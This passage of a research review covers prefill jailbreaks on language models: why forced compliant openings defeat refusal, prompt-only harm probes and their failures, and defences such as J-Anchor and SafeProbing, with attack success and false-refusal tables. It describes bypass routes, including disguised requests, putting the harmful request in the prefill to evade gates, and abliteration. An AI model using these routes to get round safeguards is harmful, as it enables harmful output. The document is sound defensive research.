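Blocking the prefill reduced harmful text by about as much in the base models as in the chat model. That would be unexpected if the prefill worked mainly by suppressing safety, because the base models have no refusal to suppress. The forced words evidently support a harmful continuation even in those models. In the chat model, harmful content fell by 33 points while refusals rose by only 21, which suggests that losing the harmful continuation doesn't always produce a refusal.

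This is strong evidence that ordinary continuation is enough to produce the effect. It doesn't show that nothing else happens in the chat model. Kwon therefore measured where the probability went when the early block made the compliant next word less likely:

$$\text{share going to refusal} = \frac{\Delta p_{\text{refuse}}}{-\Delta p_{\text{comply}}}$$

The share was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model, so safety training adds a pull towards refusal. The pull was small in absolute terms, since the compliant word lost only 5.6 percentage points. It could come from a suppressed mechanism recovering, or refusal could just be the chat model's next most likely response. Either would give a larger share in the chat model, and Kwon's experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

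Kwon looked for the same pull in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. When only these layers were given the input they would have received with the prefill blocked, the probability of the compliant word fell by 21 points in the chat model and 25 in the base model. The probability of a refusal barely changed in either model, so the extra pull doesn't seem to come from these layers.

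In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a different account, in which two sets of attention heads compete. They placed an agreeing phrase either inside the user's message or just after it, where it works as a prefill. Moving the phrase from inside the message to after it raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to between 16% and 58%, depending on the set of requests. They then found the heads that contributed most to this difference and switched them off. They called a head a safety head if attacks succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often.

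Kwon, by contrast, switched off each of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 heads in turn, and refusal never fell. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kwon used plain requests, which the model refused so reliably that losing one head might make no visible difference. Deng and colleagues tested heads during an attack, when a small change could decide the outcome. Their continuation heads also fit Kwon's account, since every language model has to continue text. Switching heads off shows that the continuation heads and safety heads can both affect the reply, but it doesn't show that a prefill weakens the safety heads.

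### How far the results carry

The full set of causal tests covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. The evidence is more mixed at 7 billion parameters. With the same prefill, the Qwen2.5-7B chat model refused 24% of harmful requests, and blocking attention to the prefill early did not raise that rate. The early block did eliminate harmful content, which remained in 23% of replies under the comparison block. This fits the view that harmful output depends on the prefill across models, while what replaces it varies by model.

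The largest model Kwon tested was Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters. The prefill cut its refusals from 100% to 15%, and the requests it complied with still had an average harm score of 0.96. Switching off single attention layers gave no sign of a compact refusal circuit either, but Kwon did not repeat the tests of position, transplantation or attention on this model.

Struppek and colleagues showed that prefills defeat refusal in far larger models, but they measured only outputs. The evidence also doesn't cover reasoning models. Kwon's seven-token window and the balance between continuation and suppression may not apply to them, since gpt-oss-120b resisted prefills much better when it could reason about the request first.

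### Detectors that read only the prompt

Providers could apply Kwon's work by checking for harm at the prompt, where the attacker's forced words have no influence, and blocking the reply to any flagged request, however that reply begins. At the prompt, the probe flagged every harmful AdvBench request that the models had complied with and no harmless Alpaca requests.

Any check that reads only the request is immune to prefills, even a list of banned words, so this immunity is weak evidence that a detector is good. The detector's value depends on how well it recognises harm, and testing on AdvBench and Alpaca makes that look easy. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier could separate these two datasets almost perfectly by final punctuation.

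On XSTest, Kwon's probe flagged 12% of harmless requests that sound alarming. It gave unsafe requests an average score of 0.49, compared with 0.97 for those in AdvBench, apparently because the XSTest requests are phrased differently. Training the probe on a second source of harmful requests raised the average for unsafe XSTest requests to 0.89, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 64%.

Other probes have similar problems. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B detected less than 1% of harmful requests from two other datasets. The researchers also rewrote harmful requests to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests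 as harmful, which suggests they had learned the phrasing.

The collapse is not always this complete. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes on three models. The probes detected over 99% of AdvBench requests, which they had not been trained on. They detected about 95% of plainly worded requests from another set, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside a jailbreak template, and they wrongly flagged 23% to 36% of harmless XSTest prompts. In every missed case where Doda could locate the original request within the template, the probe detected harm at those words, but the signal had faded by the last token, where the detector took its score. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt didn't help, because it flagged every XSTest prompt too.

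This weakness matters because attackers can combine prefills with other methods. Li and colleagues found that prefills worked far better on Claude when the attacker also disguised the request. The prefill would not affect a prompt detector, but the detector might still miss the disguised request.

It is also unclear how much a detector gains from reading activations. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared 38 ways of reading harm from 15 models, using requests reworded to be harder to classify. When activations were read at the end of the request, Zhao and colleagues' detector did worse in every model than a simple word-frequency classifier. Reading just before the reply worked better. With the threshold set to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused, the detector caught 44% of harmful requests,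 while the model itself refused 32%.

Part of that advantage came from replies that refused in unusual words, which the researchers' phrase list had missed. The reading also closely followed each model's decision to refuse, so a disguised request that gets the model to comply will tend to get past the detector too. This dependence is less of a problem against a prefill alone, which leaves the model's readiness to refuse intact at that point. But a provider could get much the same information by running the request once without the prefill and checking whether the model refuses, although that takes more compute.

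In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) made a temporary copy of the prompt, added a short instruction to classify the request, and read the activation there. Across three models and 13 datasets, this improved how well the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones by up to about four percentage points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so they don't claim that the probe reads harmfulness itself.

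Google already uses similar probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google researchers report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) that earlier designs failed on long prompts, and that both new designs and more varied training data were needed. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to a language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone. But they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

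An attacker could adapt by sending a bland request and putting the harmful one in the prefill. A detector that examines only the prompt would miss it. The header check in Any-Depth Alignment covers this case because it comes after the forced text. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a collection that included disguised requests, harmful conversations were harder to recognise right after the prompt than later in the reply. But the attacker writes some of the text that the header check uses, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that a prefill can't affect the result.

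## November 2026: the fading refusal signal and attempts to restore it

A prefill can't change what a model has already computed about the request, so its effect on refusal must appear at later positions. Yang and colleagues measured signals of harmfulness and refusal token by token, from the assistant label through the forced words and into the text the model writes itself. Both weakened along the way. The refusal signal fell nearly to the level seen for harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level. They then built J-Anchor, a defence that pushes the refusal signal back up.

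### Measuring the signals with word lists

They used the Jacobian lens, which links each word to a direction in a layer's activations. Their refusal list includes "sorry", "cannot" and "decline", and their harmfulness list includes "illegal", "dangerous" and "malicious". Both lists also have Chinese equivalents, and the harmfulness list has some Russian ones. The lens works only on single tokens, so for each model they kept the spellings that its tokenizer doesn't split.

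The directions for words on the same list overlap, so Yang and colleagues used singular value decomposition to replace them with perpendicular axes, ordered by how much of the original directions each captures. They kept enough refusal axes to account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values, but only the first harmfulness axis.

The raw reading on an axis $u$ is the cosine similarity between $u$ and the activation $h$. Since this varies between layers and positions even in harmless conversations, they calibrated it on 500 harmless prompts and their replies:

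$$z = \frac{\cos(h, u) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless readings, so a score of 0 is the harmless average. The assistant label's $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are separate from those for positions in the reply.

### Refusal fades faster than harmfulness

The token-by-token figures come from testing Llama-3.1-8B on 572 harmful requests. Every reply began with the same short prefill, which consisted of an agreement to give step-by-step instructions and the start of a numbered list. The attack succeeded on 383 requests and failed on the other 189. The table gives average scores at layer 19.

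| Signal and outcome | First forced token | Last forced token | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attack succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, attack failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, attack succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, attack failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

Yang and colleagues describe refusal as falling to the harmless level by the end of the prefill. At this layer, the refusal score was still 0.72 at that point and came close to zero only in the model's own text. The harmfulness score stayed higher, but not by much. If harmless readings follow a bell curve, a score of 1.15 is higher than about 87% of them, so a single reading would often be ambiguous.

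Every request had the same forced words, so the words can't explain the difference between the refusal signal's final reading in successful attacks (0.72) and in failed ones (1.66). But they could explain part of the signal's decline within the prefill, because Kwon found that readings on forced tokens partly reflect the words themselves. Calibration doesn't remove this problem, because it used ordinary replies to harmless prompts. Prefilling replies to harmless requests with the same words would show how much of the decline comes from the words alone.

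The scores in the model's own text are harder to interpret, because when an attack fails, the model is often writing a refusal, and a lens that reads upcoming words will find "sorry" and "cannot". Refusals also tend to call a request illegal or harmful, which may be why the harmfulness score rose to 1.80 after failed attacks.

The model's harmfulness signal at the assistant label averaged higher for requests on which the attack later succeeded (3.80) than for those on which it failed (3.38), so a stronger signal beforehand did not protect the model. The requests came from three test sets, and differences between the sets may explain the gap.

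These results are consistent with Kwon's finding that a prefill leaves the harm reading at the prompt unchanged, because Kwon read the last token of the prompt and the decline appears at the tokens after it. The drop in harmfulness from 3.80 at the label to 1.55 at the first forced token is hard to interpret because the two scores use different calibrations.

### How J-Anchor works

J-Anchor uses the reading at the assistant label to decide how strongly the model should be refusing later on. It has four steps:

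1. **Take the anchor reading.** Before the model processes any forced word, the software records the harmfulness score $z_{a,H}$ and the score $z_{a,i}$ on each refusal axis $i$.
2. **Check the gate.** It takes the larger of the harmfulness score and the score on the first refusal axis, and averages the result over three layers. If the average is 0.75 or less, the model runs normally.
3. **Set a target for each refusal axis.** The target is $z_i^{*} = \rho \max(z_{a,i},\, z_{a,H})$, where $\rho$ is 2 for Gemma and 3 for the other models. An axis whose target is zero or negative is left alone.
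4. **Correct the activation.** In every layer between 40% and 85% of the way through the network, the software adds whatever is missing along each refusal axis:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \sum_i \sigma_i \max(z_i^{*} - z_i,\, 0)\, u_i$$

On the forced words, J-Anchor corrects any axis whose score is below its target. In the model's own text, it pushes a score back up towards the target only when that score falls below the axis's anchor reading.

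Suppose there is one layer and one refusal axis, with $\rho = 2$. At the assistant label, the refusal score is 1.5 and the harmfulness score is 2.0. The gate opens because 2.0 is above 0.75, and the target is 2 × 2.0 = 4.0. At one of the forced words, the refusal score has dropped to 0.5, which is 3.5 below the target. If $\sigma$ is 0.02 and the activation has length 50, J-Anchor adds 50 × 0.02 × 3.5 = 3.5 units along the axis, which brings the score very close to 4.0. Later, while the model is writing, a refusal score of 1.8 would trigger no correction because it is above the anchor reading of 1.5. A score of 1.2 would trigger a correction of 50 × 0.02 × 2.8 = 2.8 units.

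The restoration attempts aim for more than the original refusal signal, with a target two or three times the highest anchor reading. On Llama, an average harmfulness reading of 3.80 would give a target of at least 11.4 at layer 19. When attacks failed without any defence, refusal averaged only 1.66 at the end of the prefill.

### Results by model

Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor on four open-weight models, with the short prefill and with 500-token prefills taken from an abliterated Gemma model's harmful answers. A classifier judged only the newly generated text. The table gives the range of attack success rates over three sets of harmful requests.

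| Model | Short prefill | With J-Anchor | 500-token prefill | With J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54–65% | 0–3.8% | 88–90% | 0–2.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 81–89% | 0–0.6% | 91–94% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64–79% | 0–0.3% | 83–92% | 0–1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68–82% | 0–5.0% | 82–91% | 1.0–11.5% |

A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave similar results, with at most 2.5% success for short prefills and 9.4% for long ones. The models are small. The researchers also turned off the reasoning mode of both Qwen models, so the results don't show how J-Anchor would handle a prefill placed in a model's reasoning.

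The next table compares defences on Qwen3.5-4B. The attack figures are for StrongREJECT with 500-token prefills. The last two columns show how often the model wrongly refused harmless XSTest requests, according to two judges.

| Defence | Attack success | Wrong refusals (WildGuard) | Wrong refusals (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| Constant refusal direction | 91.1% | 27.6% | 24.4% |
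| CAST | 89.5% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| AlphaSteer | 85.6% | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| Recovery training | 6.7% | 9.2% | not reported |
| Circuit Breakers | 4.2% | 9.2% | not reported |
| Inserted header, then generate | 0.0% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Inserted header, then probe | 1.3% | 40.8% | 4.8% |
| J-Anchor | 0.0% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

CAST steers towards refusal only when a request looks harmful, AlphaSteer learns a steering rule meant to leave harmless requests alone, and Circuit Breakers trains the model to disrupt its own harmful output. Recovery training, the method from 2024, teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening. On Llama-3.1-8B, 60.1% of attacks with long prefills succeeded against recovery training, compared with 0.3% against J-Anchor.

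The two inserted-header rows are versions of Any-Depth Alignment, which checks for harm partway through a reply. J-Anchor's advantage over the probe version depends on the judge. The probe version refused 40.8% of harmless requests when WildGuard judged the replies, but 4.8% when DeepSeek did, slightly below J-Anchor's rate. On Gemma, the probe version also had fewer wrong refusals than J-Anchor with DeepSeek as the judge, although it let more attacks through.

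### Costs for harmless use

WildGuard's classifications showed that J-Anchor raised wrong refusals on XSTest by no more than four percentage points on any model. On OKTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the largest rise was from 11.7% to 17.0%, on Qwen3.5-4B. DeepSeek's classifications showed a larger rise on OKTest for Gemma, from 3.0% to 11.7%.

Accuracy on two sets of 100 mathematics problems each changed by at most three points in either direction, which could easily be chance. The changes were this small largely because of the gate. Without it, accuracy on the harder set fell from 87% to 43% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 55% to 23% on Llama.

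None of the tests on harmless requests used a prefill, so they don't show what happens when a developer prefills a reply for an ordinary purpose, such as setting its format, and the request sounds alarming enough to open the gate.

### What successful restoration shows about causation

Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of J-Anchor to find out which ones matter. The table gives attack success on StrongREJECT with 500-token prefills.

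| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Correction on the forced words only | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Correction on the model's own text only | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Target without the harmfulness reading | 44.4% | 20.8% |
| Random directions | 80.5% | 59.1% |
| Refusal words read with the logit lens | 79.9% | 31.9% |
| Difference between average activations | 4.5% | 3.2% |

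In these two models, pushes in random directions with the same gate and correction rule stopped far fewer attacks, so the direction of the push clearly matters. But in Gemma, random directions reduced attack success to 0.3%. Almost any push of that strength may disrupt the harmful text, and the judge would count a garbled reply as a failed attack. Kwon's whole-activation replacements seemed to work by similar disruption.

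The method in the last row of the table finds directions by subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues did. It worked nearly as well as the J-lens on these two models, so the effect doesn't depend on the lens. Its settings were chosen on the test benchmarks, which gave it an advantage, though the prefills used there were short. Unlike J-Anchor, it needs labelled examples of harmful requests to find its direction, but J-Anchor also used 420 harmful requests to choose the layers for its gate.

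These experiments show that adding a strong enough refusal signal can stop a model from complying, but not that the model complied because the signal had faded. Kwon's results suggest that a prefill works mainly by making a harmful continuation likely, and a large increase in the refusal signal could overcome this even if the fading had played no part. A closer test would raise the signal in successful attacks only from 0.72 to 1.66, the level seen when attacks failed. Researchers could also lower the signal by the same amount without a prefill and see whether the model complied. Arditi and colleagues found some evidence that it might when they deleted the refusal direction, but they deleted it everywhere, including on the prompt.

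Leaving harmfulness out of the target made J-Anchor much weaker, even though the target was still three times the model's own refusal reading. J-Anchor therefore both restores a refusal the model had already prepared and turns the model's recognition of harm into extra refusal, which the model wasn't doing strongly enough by itself.

J-Anchor worked better when it corrected only the model's own text than when it corrected only the forced words, whereas Kwon's edit was almost useless when limited to the model's own text. The methods differ enough to explain this. Kwon added one direction at one layer over a short window, while J-Anchor can keep correcting several refusal axes in nearly half of the layers for as long as the reply lasts.

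### Checking for harm while the model writes

Another way to use what a model recognises is to stop the reply instead of steering it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after giving harmful advice. Their method, SafeProbing, temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" to an unfinished reply and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical":

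$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(d_j \mid x, y, s, d_{<j})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the reply so far, $s$ the added words and $d_1$ to $d_n$ the tokens of the ending. A low $L$ means that the model finds the disclaimer fitting. If $L$ falls below 2.0, which corresponds to an average probability of about 14% per token, the software stops the reply and returns a refusal.

Checking during the reply worked far better than checking only at the end. Against one automated jailbreak, AutoDAN-Turbo, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe replies 26.7% of the time without a defence, 28.8% with a single check at the end, and 96.0% with checks at a random 20% of steps. In an example about identity theft, $L$ was between 0.07 and 0.23 during the harmful steps but rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people from such crimes. $L$ seems to follow the latest text closely, so it is weak evidence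 that an assessment of the request persists throughout the reply.

SafeProbing uses a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model for the checks, while the original model writes the reply. Without the fine-tuning, the average rate of safe replies across three jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 93.1% to 90.3%. The fine-tuned version wrongly stopped replies to 18 harmless XSTest prompts. Checking 20% of steps made replies take 48% longer, while checking 5% added only 12% and worked almost as well. The jailbreaks in these tests were all in the user's message, so SafeProbing's performance against prefills is unknown.

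### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor against three methods that automatically search for a jailbreak prompt, and combined the resulting prompts with prefills. With a 500-token prefill, J-Anchor reduced the attacks' success rate on Qwen3.5-4B from 84–92% to 4–12%. Without a prefill, one of the methods, PAIR, still succeeded 21% of the time against J-Anchor. The searches had targeted the undefended model, so these results only show how well J-Anchor resists attacks that weren't designed to defeat it.

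Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns, was a harder test because it adjusted its messages to the defended model's replies. Combined with 500-token prefills, it succeeded in 89% of conversations without J-Anchor and 14% with it. Nearly all the remaining successes came from the gate failing to open. It never opened in 16 of the 100 conversations, and 13 of those ended in a harmful reply, compared with only one of the 84 in which it opened.

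An attacker who knows the design would therefore target the gate, but Yang and colleagues did not test such an attack. Hiding the harmful request in the prefill would probably bypass the gate, as it would any check that reads only the prompt.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did test a similar defence against attackers who optimised their prompts against it. A probe checks the prompt and, if it detects harm, the software adds a refusal direction throughout the reply. On Falcon-Mamba, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, the probe still caught all 100 attacked prompts, and 1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 15% without the defence. On a transformer, the same kind of attack weakened the probe.

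They also found that steering protected the model no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector found harm. Yang and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but one of their ablations suggests that J-Anchor's steering does help with harmless requests. When they kept the gate but gave every request the same target, Qwen3.5-4B refused 42.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 6.0% without a defence. The gate must therefore open on at least 36% of these prompts, and a fixed refusal would reject every prompt that opens it. With targets based on each request, the model refused 6.4%.

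### Why control of the weights defeats these defences

The checks in J-Anchor and SafeProbing run alongside a model, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out, just as they can leave out a block on prefills. Bosco and Srinivasan assume that the attacker can't change the model's parameters or the detector. Recovery training and Circuit Breakers change the model's parameters, so a downloaded copy includes those changes, though its owner can still edit or retrain it.

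Editing the parameters can also weaken the signals that a defence relies on. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) applied the J-lens to six models at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. For 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones with alarming wording, it counted how many of the top 100 words in each layer came from a list of safety words. In Qwen3-4B, a harmful request had a higher count than a harmless one 97.3% of the time. In an abliterated copy, the figure was 59.3%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The copy gave harmful answers to 90.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 4.8% for the original.

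Llorente-Saguer, by contrast, found that probes detect harm about as well in abliterated models as in the originals. The results may differ because the word list mixes words about danger with words of refusal such as "cannot" and "apologize". Abliteration cut the average count of safety words from 442 to 19 on harmful requests, and from 72 to 19 on harmless ones. The edited model may still represent harm in a way that probes can detect but that no longer leads to those words. J-Anchor's gate also relies on words of refusal and harm, so it might fail to open on an abliterated model, though nobody has tested this.

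Even in unedited models, a clear danger signal before the reply doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Qwen3-1.7B separated harmful from harmless requests 89.5% of the time, but without any attack it still gave harmful answers to 20.4% of the harmful requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues note that their measure is correlational and depends on the choice of words, so it can't show which signals the models use when they refuse.

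J-Anchor is therefore most useful to a provider that hosts a model and doesn't want to reject prefills altogether.
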